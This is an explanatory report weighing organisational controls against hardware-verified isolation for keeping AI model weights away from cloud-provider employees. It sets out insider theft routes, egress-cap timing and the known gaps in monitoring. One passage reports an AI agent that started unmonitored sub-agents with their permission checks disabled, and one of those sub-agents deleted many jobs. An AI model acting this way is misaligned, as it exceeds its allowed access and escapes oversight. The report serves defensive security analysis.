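# Whether other controls can replace zero trust in protecting AI model weights from cloud-provider employees

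## Model weights on rented machines, and what "zero trust" and "compensating control" mean

Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model. Many AI developers run their models on machines that belong to cloud providers such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which puts the weights near the provider's employees, who might copy them. One way to address this risk is to use hardware that keeps the weights unreadable to the provider's staff and proves that it does so. Where that hardware is missing or incomplete, the developer must rely on organisational controls, monitoring and physical security, and security specialists disagree about whether these are an adequate substitute.

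A copy of the weights would be worth a great deal to a thief. RAND (2024), a US research organisation, cited a reported training cost of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4, and put the cost of running a model at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (pieces of words). Besides the weights, the thief would need only computing power and the model's architecture (the layout of the operations that use the weights), which the thief may be able to infer from the weights. Any limits the developer placed on its own service would not apply to the copy.

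### How weights reach the machine, and why it has to decrypt them

The largest models have between hundreds of billions and a few trillion parameters, according to *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design paper by the AI security company Pattern Labs and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. At two bytes each, a trillion parameters take up two terabytes. The paper gives a reference design for loading model weights safely onto a rented machine. The design doesn't describe any service in operation, but its stages are much the same wherever a developer encrypts its weights.

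Security engineers distinguish data at rest (in storage), data in transit (crossing a network) and data in use (in the memory of a machine that is working on it). The weights pass through each state in turn. The developer encrypts the finished file and uploads it to the provider's cloud storage, so anyone who copies it from there gets ciphertext. A key management service (KMS) holds the decryption key or, more often, a second key that decrypts the first. When an inference server (a machine that runs a finished model for users) starts up, a small program called a loader fetches the file, which is still encrypted in transit. The loader then gets the key from the KMS, decrypts the weights and sends them to the accelerators, the specialised chips that do the arithmetic, at which point the weights are in use.

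The weights have to be unencrypted at that stage because answering a query means doing arithmetic on them. The server turns the user's text into numbers and multiplies those numbers by large grids of weights, layer after layer, until it has the numbers for the next piece of text. Homomorphic encryption, a branch of cryptography, allows calculation on data without decrypting it, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic judged it too immature for the scale and speed that AI inference requires. Shielding only the main processor does not help much either, because the weights also pass through the memory of the graphics chips, as the AI company Cohere points out in its *Confidential Computing Primer*.

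The weights are also exposed for long periods, because a commercial model has to be online almost constantly. RAND observed that this limits how far a developer can isolate the model. The unencrypted weights stay in accelerator memory for as long as the server is running the model. Ordinary encryption protects the file in storage and in transit, so the argument about cloud employees concerns the weights in use and the keys that give access to them.

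### Four kinds of provider employee

Cohere's *Security Model* describes the infrastructure provider as a highly privileged party that, without special hardware protection, can read anything in a host machine's memory. But particular employees would have to do the reading, and their access differs a good deal, so it helps to separate four roles.

A data-centre technician physically handles servers, disks, memory modules and the connections between processor and accelerator. The job needs no system password, and a technician who wanted the weights would attack the hardware directly, for instance by attaching a probe to the wiring that carries data to and from memory.

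An administrator has system privileges and may never enter the building. Administrators exercise some of these privileges through the control plane, the administrative interfaces that staff use to shut down, copy or reconfigure cloud machines and change their security rules. Someone who cannot read a server's memory might still be able to loosen the rule that controls access to its key. Pattern Labs and Anthropic give the example of an attacker who takes over the developer's own administrator account at Amazon, finds the encrypted weights in storage and the matching entry in Amazon's KMS, and edits one policy to gain permission to decrypt them. They treat a compromise of the provider itself as part of the same threat.

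The platform engineer writes the provider's software or firmware, including the hypervisor, the program that divides one physical machine into several virtual ones and so runs beneath all of the customer's software. A malicious change to this code could reach many machines at once and would arrive as an ordinary update.

The executive may have no login and may not know how to copy a server's memory, but has authority over the people in the other roles, including the power to change the rules they work under.

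### Zero-trust architecture: a way to build a network

"Zero trust" began as an idea about company networks. The traditional network had a guarded edge and an unguarded interior, so an intruder who got past the firewall could move around freely. The analyst John Kindervag coined the term for the opposite approach. *Zero Trust Architecture* (Rose, Borchert and colleagues, 2020), Special Publication 800-207 of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), gave it what has become a standard definition. Its premise is that "trust is never granted implicitly but must be continually evaluated". Designers assume that an attacker is already on the network, so users gain no trust from being inside it or using a company-owned laptop.

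Suppose an administrator wants to open a session on a server. The request goes to a policy enforcement point, a gate in front of the server. A policy decision point controls the gate and has two parts. The policy engine checks the request against the organisation's rules, taking into account who is asking, the condition of the device, the time and place, and how this person normally behaves. The policy administrator, which is software, then instructs the gate to open or refuse the connection. The gate monitors the session and can cut it off. Approval covers only that server, with the fewest privileges the task needs.

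Under the definition, access is decided for each request. In practice the standard is a little looser. Under the detailed principles, access is granted for each session, and Rose and colleagues allow the check to have happened "sometime recently" rather than immediately before. According to the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *A zero trust approach to security architecture* (2023), the main purpose of zero trust is to prevent lateral movement, in which an intruder moves from one compromised machine or account to others.

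For model weights, the most important limitation is that a checkpoint cannot enforce any policy on what happens beyond it. Rose and colleagues illustrate this with an airport, where security staff trust all passengers equally once they have passed through the checkpoint into the boarding area. The remedy is to move checkpoints closer to whatever needs protection, until the trusted area behind each one is as small as possible. But while weights are in use, the trusted area cannot be smaller than the memory in which the chip is working on them, and a network checkpoint cannot go inside that memory.

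### The zero-trust relationship: a developer and its provider

The phrase took on another meaning in autumn 2025, in an argument about Anthropic's security commitments. A post on the forum LessWrong, *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, argued that a developer's weights are no more secure than its cloud providers. It also argued that Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to withstand corporate espionage teams at those providers, and that the company probably could not. Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, commented on the post, and the discussion turned to what Anthropic had promised and whether other safeguards were enough.

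In that discussion, a "zero trust relationship" meant one in which the developer does not have to trust the provider's staff at all. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe the same aim without using the phrase. They say a model's owner wants its weights to stay confidential without having to trust the company that hosts it. This is done with a trusted execution environment (TEE), a part of a processor whose memory the hardware shields from everything else on the machine, including the operating system and the machine's administrators. The hardware also produces an attestation, a signed statement of which code it is running, and the developer can withhold the decryption key unless the attestation shows the expected code. For planning purposes, the attacker is assumed to control everything outside the TEE.

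A zero-trust architecture and a zero-trust relationship are different kinds of protection, and a provider can have either without the other. The provider's own staff run a zero-trust architecture, which governs requests. A zero-trust relationship is meant to hold even if those staff are hostile. Participants in the 2025 argument sometimes confused the two. For example, one objection to relying on a zero-trust relationship was that experienced state hackers regard breaking into zero-trust networks as routine, which is a point about the architecture.

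Anthropic did not claim to have a complete zero-trust relationship at the time. Its *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* (June 2025) described a system the company was working on and explained that the features needed to share encrypted memory between a host machine and an accelerator were not yet well established. Until they were, Anthropic would rely on its compute providers to secure the physical data centre and the hypervisor. The variety of hardware makes this gap harder to close, because each type of chip has its own security design and a thief can choose the weakest. By November 2025, according to elsiejang1's *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads*, Anthropic had partnerships with Amazon, Google and Microsoft and was using Amazon's Trainium and Inferentia chips, Google's TPUs and Nvidia's GPUs.

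### What each kind of zero trust stops

A zero-trust architecture stops a technician from gaining the network's trust just by plugging a laptop into a rack. It does not stop a probe on a memory bus, because the probe makes no access request that the architecture could check. *Architectures for Protecting Cloud Data Planes* (Dasher, Envid and Calder, 2022), a paper by three Google employees that covers zero trust for cloud applications, expressly leaves hardware-level security out of scope.

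A zero-trust relationship addresses the probe directly. If the hardware encrypts memory, the technician reads ciphertext. But Anthropic claimed only that encrypted memory protects against "some forms of physical attack." If an accelerator has no TEE of its own, engineers can attach it to a TEE on the main processor. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that this workaround is not airtight, because data passes from the processor to the accelerator unencrypted. A technician can reach the hardware that carries this data.

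Zero trust architecture is most useful against the administrator. It confines each account to the resources its owner needs, and it can flag and refuse unusual behaviour, which makes a stolen password much less valuable. Rose and colleagues describe two remaining weaknesses. A malicious employee can still reach whatever their account has permission to reach, as when a human resources employee uses the staff database. An administrator who can edit the policy engine's rules may also be able to make unapproved changes, so Rose and colleagues recommend monitoring these administrators and logging every change for auditors to examine. Neither case requires breaking the architecture, because the 	account already has the permissions it needs.

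With a TEE, the same administrator can still switch the server off but can't read its memory. The key becomes the weak point, because if the KMS belongs to the provider, someone with enough power over its policies could authorise a decryption that the developer never intended. The developer can keep the provider's staff from editing those policies by running its own KMS elsewhere. It then has to build the service securely and connect it over an outside network, which Pattern Labs and Anthropic regard as a hard engineering task.

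A zero-trust architecture can control who logs in to the system where the provider keeps its source code. It offers much less protection against a platform engineer whose job is to change that code, because the finished hypervisor runs beneath the customer's virtual machines and can act on them without passing the architecture's access checks. Dasher and colleagues also leave the software supply chain out of scope.

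Attestation is a real obstacle to this person. As a machine starts, the hardware computes a hash of the software it loads, a short fingerprint that changes if the software does. If an engineer tampers with the loader, the fingerprint no longer matches and the KMS withholds the key. This works only for software that the hardware measures, and only if the measuring equipment has not been compromised. Pattern Labs and Anthropic write that the provider "must guarantee" that nobody has compromised it, for example by leaking the private key that signs the attestations. So even in a zero-trust relationship, the developer still depends on the people who build and certify the security hardware, though no longer on everyone who runs the machines.

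A zero-trust architecture does not grant access based on rank, so a vice-president who tries to log in to an inference server should be refused like anyone else without authorisation. But if the executive orders a subordinate with authorised access to do it, the request will be valid and won't show who gave the order. An executive may also have the authority to get the access rules changed.

A zero-trust relationship protects against the executive indirectly, because most subordinates, including the technician and the administrator, cannot hand over weights they cannot read. The exceptions are the people who look after the security hardware. At a provider that supplies its own, as Amazon does with its Nitro System, those people also answer to the provider's executives. Whether anyone could order them to hand over the weights and keep the order secret depends on the organisation, not on cryptography.

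### Levels of security, and what counts as a substitute

How much protection the weights need depends on who might try to steal them. Drawing on published sources and interviews with 32 experts, RAND defined five security levels, SL1 to SL5, ranked by the strength of the attacker each should withstand. SL4 and SL5 cover attackers from leading state-sponsored groups to the most capable nation-states. According to a summary by Pattern Labs and Anthropic, RAND strongly recommends confidential computing (running the work inside an attested TEE) for these two levels where it is available. The TEE should be protected against physical attack, and the key should be generated inside it and stay there.

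A developer that lacks such a TEE may say that it has compensating controls. NIST's glossary entry *compensating controls* defines them as controls that an organisation uses in place of those in a standard baseline and that provide "equivalent or comparable protection". An older entry, *compensating security control*, adds that they may be management, operational or technical. The definition therefore allows an organisation to replace a technical control with an organisational one if the protection is comparable, but it doesn't explain how to judge whether it is.

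An appendix to the PCI Security Standards Council's *Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard* (2024), usually known as PCI DSS, gives the conditions under which a business may substitute one control for another. The business must first have a legitimate, documented technical or business constraint that prevents it from meeting the requirement as written. Chips that do not support confidential computing seem to be such a constraint. A preference for doing things differently does not qualify, and the standard has a separate procedure for that. The substitute must then pass several tests, which are also a reasonable way to judge a claim that other safeguards offset the lack of a zero-trust relationship.

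A compensating control must meet the intent and rigour of the original requirement. Zero trust is intended to keep the weights secret even if a provider employee turns dishonest. Background checks are useful because they make dishonesty less likely, but they would not be enough on their own because they don't protect the weights once an employee turns dishonest. Controls that catch or block a dishonest employee come closer to meeting that intent.

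A compensating control must also give a similar level of defence, enough to offset the risk that the original requirement addressed. For model weights, this has to be assessed separately for each role, because requiring administrators to get a colleague's approval may protect well against an administrator but not against a technician with a probe.

A compensating control must also go "above and beyond" what the rules already require. In the council's example, a business fails to encrypt administrators' passwords as they cross the network. It cannot count its strong passwords and its lockout after failed attempts as compensating controls, because the standard already requires them and neither prevents anyone from intercepting a password in transit. By the same reasoning, a developer whose security standard already requires it to cap how much data can leave a protected network cannot also count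 that cap as the replacement for hardware isolation. Existing measures can still contribute in combination with new ones. For example, a business waiting for a software patch may isolate the vulnerable system, restrict which devices can connect to it and monitor all the traffic that reaches it. The council accepts that combination as a possible compensating control.

Finally, the substitute must address the additional risk of not meeting the requirement. An earlier version of the standard, which the security vendor Twosense quotes in *Compensating Controls for PCI DSS*, called for a control "commensurate with" that risk. The older wording makes it clearer that the control must be in proportion to the risk, so substitute controls have to achieve more when a stolen model could do more damage.

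Under the current standard, a compensating control also has to work both now and in the future, and an assessor has to re-examine it every year. The council stresses in *PCI SSC Publishes New Guidance on Compensating Controls and the Customized Approach* that the assessor cannot be someone who helped design the control. It also cautions that a control that works in one environment may not work in another, because its effectiveness depends on its configuration and the other controls around it. A cloud provider's good record of protecting one customer's encrypted files is therefore weak evidence that it can protect another customer's weights, which sit unencrypted in an accelerator's memory.

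## The case that layered controls are enough

In the October 2025 discussion on LessWrong, a critic of Anthropic pointed out that the big cloud companies did not offer a zero-trust relationship, in which hardware keeps the weights unreadable to the provider's staff. Dave Kasten replied that this was not news and defended the view that a developer can manage without one. He said that many customers rent machines from companies whose staff could in principle read their data, and that security professionals have developed many compensating controls, technical and non-technical, to reduce the risk. He argued that anyone who thought the weights were poorly protected would have to explain why those controls fail.

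### What Kasten asked critics to show

Critics had named a thief (an insider at the provider) and a goal (a copy of the weights). Kasten asked which class of attack they expected and why the existing safeguards would not stop it, and he said that a good answer would easily change his mind. Security teams have a practical reason to insist on this detail, because "an insider takes the weights" is too vague to test a defence against. If the attack is described as an administrator editing a key policy at night and then downloading the file, they can check whether each step runs into a control.

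Kasten also described the protection as he understood it. The weights ran inside a fairly locked-down trusted execution environment (TEE). A hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device for storing keys, released keys only when the TEE needed them. Both were in a data centre whose owner had already planned for dishonest staff. Kasten asked which of these parts an insider could attack, and why it should matter that the insider worked for the provider rather than for Anthropic.

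Anthropic also employs people who could try to copy the weights, and it restrains them largely with approvals, restrictions and logs. If those controls are enough for Anthropic's staff, they should be enough for a cloud provider's staff, as long as the provider runs them equally well. Kasten's sketch was probably too generous, because Anthropic did not claim to have a complete zero-trust relationship with its providers. Organisational and physical controls must therefore provide more of the protection than Kasten supposed.

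Kasten added that zero trust would not be enough either, because the providers' staff include former state hackers who are used to breaking into zero-trust networks. He admitted that this might count against his own position, and to some extent it does, because people with that background may also know how to get around approvals and logs. His argument applies more to zero-trust architecture than to a zero-trust relationship, but even in such a relationship the developer depends on the makers of the security hardware. Both approaches therefore leave some people whom only other controls can restrain.

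He argued hypothetically that the risk would fall substantially if Anthropic worked hard to become highly confident that Amazon's own processes protect against Amazon's insiders, and could also be confident that Amazon kept following them. Layering makes this plausible. Suppose a thief has to get past three controls, each of which misses one attempt in five. If they fail independently, all three miss one attempt in 125. But if the thief can switch off two of them, the remaining control still misses one in five. Much therefore depends on which employees each control constrains.

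### The controls Anthropic has published

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) accompanied the launch of Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. It describes the company's ASL-3 Security Standard and a selection from more than 100 new controls. The weight-security appendix of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, picks out ten. They are:

- limits on outgoing data
- approval by a second employee
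- allow-listing of software
- hardware security keys
- authorisation of devices
- restrictions on cloud storage
- short sessions for privileged accounts
- separation of networks
- central monitoring
- a rule that rejects privileged operations from unapproved network locations

A second Risk Report, published in August, lists the same ten controls, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on a security blog. Anthropic redacted caveats on six of the controls and did not say which.

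Most of these controls apply to Anthropic's own employees, laptops and accounts. The line that covers cloud providers is in the May 2025 report, in a table that matches measures to the standard's requirements. Anthropic wrote that third-party partners must implement "equivalent security controls", such as multi-party code review, role-based access, insider threat protections, audit logging, penetration testing and approval controls for access to model deployments. This entry matters more to Kasten's argument than the list of ten because it makes a partner's internal procedures an Anthropic requirement. However, it is a single sentence and names no provider. Anthropic and the provider therefore each run a version of every control, and Anthropic has described its own in some detail but published much less about the provider's.

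### Approval from a second person, for a limited time

Multi-party authorisation prevents any one person from opening a sensitive system alone. Anthropic's *Frontier Model Security* (2023) compares it to a vault that needs two people with two keys. No one has permanent access to critical systems. An employee who needs access asks a coworker for it, gives a business reason, and receives it for a limited time. Anthropic wanted developers to use this control on every system that trains or hosts an advanced model, and noted that major technology companies already used it widely against insiders and the most advanced attackers. This supports Kasten's view that cloud companies know how to do it.

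By May 2025 Anthropic had automated the procedure for its own weights. The employee authenticates with a physical security key and writes a justification, and a second person authorises the request when it is made. The permission then expires automatically.

The benefit of requiring a second person's approval depends on how a thief gets it. If one employee in a thousand would steal the weights, the chance that two chosen at random would both be willing is about one in a million. But a thief can improve those odds by waiting for a colleague who approves everything, or by writing a justification that an honest colleague has no reason to doubt. The rule works best where approvers understand the requests and get few enough to read each one.

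Time limits address the risks of standing access, which lets a dishonest administrator choose when to act and keeps a stolen password working until somebody notices. If access expires, every new session requires a new request and leaves a record. Anthropic makes its privileged cloud accounts authenticate again every hour. This seriously hinders an outsider with a stolen login, but only slightly hinders the account's real owner, who can log in again.

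Both controls restrict the administrator most. The equivalent control for the platform engineer is code review, in which someone else must approve a change before it goes into the product. Anthropic requires extra reviews of some changes to the repositories that hold its weights and security infrastructure. It also requires cryptographic signatures that tie each change in those repositories to its author, and it assigns critical parts of the code to designated teams. A reviewer can still miss a well-disguised flaw. An executive who wants the weights now needs at least two subordinates to cooperate, which makes it more likely that someone will refuse or report the plan. The technician makes no request, so a colleague has nothing to approve.

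### Approved software and approved machines

A computer that uses allow-listing runs only approved programs, which it identifies by their fingerprints or their publishers' signatures. It blocks any other program, however it arrived and even if no one has seen it before. Ordinary antivirus software, by contrast, blocks programs it recognises as bad.

Anthropic uses allow-listing on employee devices. In the May 2025 report, it claimed that allow-listing, combined with software that monitors those devices for signs of attack, blocks "less sophisticated malware". The main target is an outsider who tricks an employee into opening an infected file. To guard against its own administrators, a cloud provider would have to maintain an allow-list on the servers that hold the weights. The list would stop an administrator from installing a tool that copies memory, but not from misusing approved tools,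 and repairs may require some that can copy a running machine. Anyone who can edit the list can defeat it, so edits also need a second approver. Allow-listing would not stop a platform engineer, whose code is on the list by design, or a technician with a probe, which isn't a program running on the server.

Several other controls on Anthropic's list make stolen credentials less useful. Only approved devices can log in to the systems that hold weights, login requires a physical key, and sensitive operations fail if the request comes from an unapproved network. A criminal who obtains an employee's login token therefore cannot use it from home. These checks do much less against a provider employee working on the provider's equipment, who may have an approved device and location or may use management tools that don't go through Anthropic's login system.

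The restrictions on cloud storage also depend on the provider. They stop anyone from writing the weights to a location outside Anthropic's perimeter, and Anthropic enforces them through the cloud's own policy features. The provider's software allows or blocks each write, so the control is only as strong as the provider's rules about who can change that software and its settings.

### Logging and anomaly detection

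Logging can help detect theft, but it does not block anything. Machines send records of logins, key requests, policy changes and file transfers to a central store, where software compares them with normal activity and raises an alert when something looks wrong. An investigator then has to decide whether the activity was theft. Anthropic also uses honeypots, which are decoys that nobody has a legitimate reason to open, so any contact with one is suspicious.

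Logging restrains an administrator only if the records go somewhere the administrator cannot edit and someone outside the administrator's team reads the alerts. Logs also help with the platform engineer, mostly after the fact, by showing who changed what. An executive's order may leave no record, but a subordinate who carries it out on a computer will leave one. A memory probe itself creates no log entry. The technician might have to take the server offline to attach it, and that outage would show up, but servers in a large data centre fail often enough that another outage may not attract attention.

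The usual weakness of monitoring is incomplete coverage, and the August Risk Report contains an example from inside Anthropic. According to ai.rud.is, an employee whose AI use Anthropic did not log gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. Old instructions caused the agent to start other agents with their permission checks turned off, and these were not monitored either. Staff found out because one of them deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs but cannot confirm this without a monitoring record. No one was trying to steal anything, but if an agent had copied model weights instead, staff might not have noticed, because copying deletes nothing.

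Anthropic plans to close such gaps. According to the blogger thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, the company aims for an "eyes on everything" state, in which it would keep central logs of all critical AI development work and use AI to search them for security threats and worrying behaviour by human and AI insiders. The goal covers Anthropic's internal development and would not show the company what a cloud provider's staff do beneath its virtual machines.

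### Egress limits, and what they buy

An egress limit caps how fast data can leave the protected network. This helps protect model weights because the weight file is enormous, while the output customers pay for, mostly text, is small. At around four bytes per token, a link of 100 kilobytes per second can carry about 25,000 tokens of output a second, but copying a large model's weights over it would be very slow.

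If a cap limits how fast data can leave, the time needed to steal a model's weights is their total size divided by the capped rate. One trillion parameters at one byte each take up one terabyte. At 100 megabytes per second, the transfer takes 10,000 seconds, or a little under three hours. Lowering the cap tenfold makes the transfer take ten times as long.

| Cap on outgoing data | One byte per parameter (1 TB) | Two bytes per parameter (2 TB) |
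|---|---|---|
| 100 MB/s | 2.8 hours | 5.6 hours |
| 1 MB/s | 11.6 days | 23 days |
| 100 kB/s | 116 days | 231 days |

The bandwidth cap means that a theft that could otherwise finish overnight takes weeks or months. This gives the security team time to detect the theft through monitoring and cut the connection before the whole file is copied. A developer can also calculate the cap from the time it needs to detect a theft. If it thinks it needs 30 days to be sure of catching a thief, a one-terabyte model requires a cap of about 386 kilobytes per second.

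A thief willing to accept a slightly worse model could round each weight to half a byte before sending it, which would cut the 116 days to 58. If the cap applies to each machine separately, ten machines sending different parts of the file would finish ten times sooner, so the cap has to apply to the total traffic through all exits. A developer also has to send multi-terabyte files to its providers whenever it launches a model, so it needs at least one fast route that has its own approvals and is closed to ordinary traffic.

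In May 2025, Anthropic described its egress controls as preliminary and gave no rate. It expected that "over time" the limits would become low enough to make undetected theft very difficult, even for an attacker who had otherwise significantly compromised its systems. The claim in the February 2026 list is more modest: the controls make the theft of multi-terabyte weights "more time-consuming and detectable". Without the rate, outsiders can't tell which row of the table applies.

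Even a very low cap applies only to the network, so a technician who has obtained readable weights can copy them to a drive and carry it out of the building. A portable drive can hold a terabyte, so the theft would take only as long as filling the drive and leaving, rather than 116 days. The thief would still have to obtain the weights in readable form, but the cap doesn't make that harder.

A cap on outbound data is also weaker when someone else runs the network. In a rented data centre, the provider owns the routers and writes the software that connects virtual machines, and that software enforces any cap Anthropic sets in its cloud account. A provider administrator with enough privileges may be able to raise the cap, or to copy a virtual machine's memory from the physical server it runs on and send it out over the provider's management network, where the cap does not apply. The cap therefore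 works well against Anthropic's own staff and outside hackers, but it constrains a provider's administrator only if the provider requires approval for network changes and logs them. Amazon says it designed its Nitro System to give its own operators no access to customers' data, which would make this kind of theft much harder.

### Vetting, locked doors and the law

None of the controls described so far does much about a technician with a probe. The ones that do are older than computing.

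Before giving anyone access to a server, an employer can vet them by checking their identity, work history and criminal record. For sensitive posts, it may also look at debts and foreign connections and repeat the checks every few years. Vetting applies to all four roles, although a company may be less inclined to investigate its executives than its technicians. But each check covers only a person's circumstances at the time, and a technician who was honest when hired can later fall into debt or be threatened. Anthropic includes coercion of employees among the physical attacks it plans for.

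Access control at the data hall (the room that holds the servers) is the main defence against the technician. A provider can require a badge, a fingerprint and an assigned repair for entry. It can also lock individual racks, send technicians in pairs, film the aisles and search people for storage devices as they leave. The exit search matters most for weights, because the egress limit does not stop someone from carrying them out on a storage device. These measures do not protect against an administrator who works remotely.

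They also apply to the attack that Kasten's critic eventually named, in which a senior Amazon executive goes to an inference server and tampers with the hardware until it writes the unencrypted weights to storage, or reads them from the wiring that carries data to and from memory. That is specific enough to meet Kasten's demand. A well-run data hall can partly defend against this attack, since an executive has no repair to carry out and would look out of place beside an open server. The defense is weaker if the executive can tell the guards to stand aside, or can have an ordinary technician do the work under an ordinary repair order.

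Anthropic has published little about this layer. Its May 2025 report lists layered office security, monitoring, guest management and secure destruction of storage media as physical controls. Most of these protect Anthropic's own premises, but the weights are on machines in another company's buildings. The "insider threat protections" that Anthropic requires of partners could well include searches and locked racks, but Anthropic does not say so. The public case for layered controls is therefore weakest for the technician, and the developer's software restrictions cannot make up for that weakness.

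Contracts bind the provider as a company and, through it, its executives. They can require the provider to maintain certain controls, admit auditors, report incidents quickly and pay damages. A provider that stole from a customer would also frighten its other customers, who trust it with their own secrets. Individuals face criminal penalties, which in the United States are up to ten years in prison for stealing a trade secret, or fifteen if the thief means to benefit a foreign government.

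Deterrence works on people who expect to be identified and have something to lose. It therefore depends on the logs and cameras, and it is weak against an employee who plans to leave for a country that will protect him. Damages are also a poor remedy, because a court cannot make sure that every copy of the stolen weights has been deleted.

### The comparison with classified clouds

Kasten also pointed out that some providers run clouds for the US government that hold information classified as Top Secret/SCI (sensitive compartmented information, a category for intelligence material with extra restrictions on who may see it). Such a company presumably has some of the best protection against insiders anywhere, and Kasten asked why anyone should expect its controls around a model to be inadequate.

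The comparison is reasonable evidence that an organisation could protect unencrypted data from the people who run the building, since governments have long used clearances, guarded rooms and supervision to do something similar. The critic conceded that one could build such a data centre, but objected that, as far as he knew, Claude's weights were in Amazon's ordinary data centres.

The inventory of models in the February 2026 report supports his claim for the main commercial models. Anthropic served Claude Opus 4.6, its best model at the time, directly and through the commercial platforms of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Amazon's Secret and Top Secret clouds ran Claude Gov, a variant for national security work whose most capable base was the older Claude Sonnet 4.5. The safeguards listed for Claude Gov cover who may use it (people with at least a Secret clearance, working from accredited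 networks) but not who may open the server racks.

Even excellent protection in the classified cloud would not help the commercial copies, because a thief can choose which copy to steal. But a developer could ask for similar protection in the commercial cloud. A provider that can guard a classified data hall can in principle put similar guards, clearances and searches around the commercial machines that hold a customer's most valuable model. The developer would presumably have to pay for this and accept less flexibility about where its model runs.

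### Whether the controls keep running

Kasten's hypothetical included the condition that Anthropic could be confident the provider's processes were still operating. This is a weak point for organisational controls, which can stop working without anything breaking. A logging rule may leave out a new kind of machine, or approvers may start approving requests out of habit.

In its August Risk Report, Anthropic disclosed a lapse of this kind in one of its own safeguards. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, from May 2025 to April 2026 the classifiers that should block help with biological weapons did not run on the traffic of outside contractors who rate the model's answers. According to ai.rud.is, there were about 50,000 contractors, and the setting that disabled the classifiers also disabled the record of what they would have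 flagged. Anthropic later searched the transcripts it had kept and found no evidence of concerning misuse.

This safeguard filtered conversations and has no direct bearing on how well anyone guards the weights, but its lapse is relevant to the proviso. It was one of the main protections Anthropic announced in May 2025, and Anthropic controlled it, yet it was off for part of the traffic for eleven months before anyone noticed. A developer will usually find it harder to spot a similar lapse at a cloud provider, where it cannot check the settings itself, and an annual audit could miss most of the lapse.

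### How much protection Anthropic claims

Kasten's argument depends on the controls working against insiders at the provider, but Anthropic's published claims are narrower. In February 2026 Anthropic wrote that its ASL-3 protections cover most non-state attackers and unsophisticated insiders. Sophisticated insiders, whom it defines as those with persistent access to systems that process the weights or the ability to request temporary access, were out of scope. Defending against them would take security investments "beyond what we've currently achieved". Whether Anthropic's use of "insider" includes a cloud company's employees is disputed. If it does, an administrator at the provider who can request access to the host machines is out of scope. A technician who has physical access but no login is harder to classify.

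Sophisticated insiders were still out of scope in the August report, which covers the period to 15 July 2026. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic said that no frontier developer, itself included, could yet stop such attackers. The models had improved in the meantime, and thezvi objects that Anthropic still applied only ASL-3 precautions when it had an internal system, Model 2, that was somewhat more capable than anything it had released.

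Anthropic also expects weight theft to become harder to prevent. The reasons ai.rud.is reports include that attackers are improving faster than defences, and that tighter checks on customers and better defences against copying a model through its answers make theft comparatively more attractive. The reason most relevant to Kasten's case is that new computing capacity keeps coming online at providers whose security varies in maturity. His hypothetical was about Amazon, a large and experienced company that also guards government secrets. A developer that relies on layered controls needs them to work at every company that holds a copy of the weights, including the newest and least experienced.

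## The case that only hardware-verified isolation is enough

Kasten was answering a critic, Oliver Habryka, who runs the LessWrong forum. Habryka gave his full reasoning in November 2025 in *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*. He argued that the controls Kasten relied on would not stop a cloud executive from having a server opened and the weights copied, because the executive has authority over the people who operate those controls. If Habryka is right, the developer needs protection that does not depend on the provider's staff, which is what zero trust means when it describes the relationship between developer and provider. A zero-trust network architecture would not help, because the provider's own staff would run it.

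### The argument from physical access

Habryka's reasoning comes down to four steps:

1. The weights are no safer than the machines they run on. Amazon and Google offered Claude in many of their cloud regions, and Microsoft had just announced that it would offer Claude too. Habryka inferred that copies of the weights sit in a large number of ordinary data centres, without the precautions of a high-security government cloud.
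2. An executive at the provider can give a team physical access to those machines and hide the fact. The team might make small changes to the access logs, or arrange for a new Claude server to start up on a different machine from the one it is supposed to use.
3. Someone with unlimited physical access to a machine can get a copy of its memory. Habryka thought a competent team could do this without much difficulty.
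4. Controls that depend on people following procedures therefore fail together. The order that opens the server rack also takes care of the guard, the log and the second approver.

Habryka implied the last step of the argument more than he stated it, but that step answers Kasten. The three independent controls together miss only one attempt in 125. If one attempt in ten has the backing of an executive who can switch off all three, every one of those attempts succeeds, and the overall failure rate rises to about 10.7%. A fourth control of the same kind lowers it only to 10.1%, because the executive backs nearly all the thefts that succeed.

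The one-in-ten figure only illustrates the arithmetic. Habryka estimated about a 50% chance that at least one of the three companies has a team capable of such a theft, and about a 6% chance that any of them would think an attempt worth the risk within a year. He argued that accepting this risk broke a promise in Anthropic's policy, as he read it, but he did not call the company reckless for accepting it.

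Some steps in this argument are better supported than others. Claude runs in many commercial data centres, but Habryka suspected, without much confidence, that Microsoft's were less secure than the others, which would let in attackers with far less authority than an executive.

Habryka had much less evidence for what an executive could do without being caught. He thought it unlikely that Anthropic had access to the providers' cameras or to tamper-proof entry logs. Even if it did, it could hardly confirm that the cameras covered the right servers or that the servers were where the provider said they were. These are reasonable guesses about how data centres work, but he offered no case of an executive doing anything similar. The executive would also need help from people who could find the right machine, open it and alter the records, and any of them might refuse. Holden Karnofsky, who works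 at Anthropic, guessed in reply that people who can log in to the same machines, but have no authorised access to the weights, would find it quite difficult to take them, though he wasn't confident of this.

Habryka's claim that someone holding the machine can read its memory is fair for an ordinary server, where the data in memory is unencrypted. Hardware that encrypts memory is meant to prevent this, so the dispute is about that hardware.

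The argument also does not show that hardware is the only answer, since Habryka had conceded to Kasten that someone could build a data centre that kept its own executives out. It does show that, in an ordinary commercial data centre, adding procedures under the same management does little to protect against that management.

### How confidential inference works

In June 2025, Pattern Labs (now Irregular) and Anthropic published a design meant to make possessing the machine useless to a thief. On its website, Irregular describes an arrangement in which even the provider's administrators cannot see the model while it runs.

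The developer encrypts the weights and leaves them in ordinary cloud storage. When customers need a new server, the provider's host machine starts a TEE, also called a secure enclave. The enclave has no network connection of its own and can communicate only through one predefined channel to the host. Programs run by the provider on the host pass in the encrypted file and relay messages in both directions.

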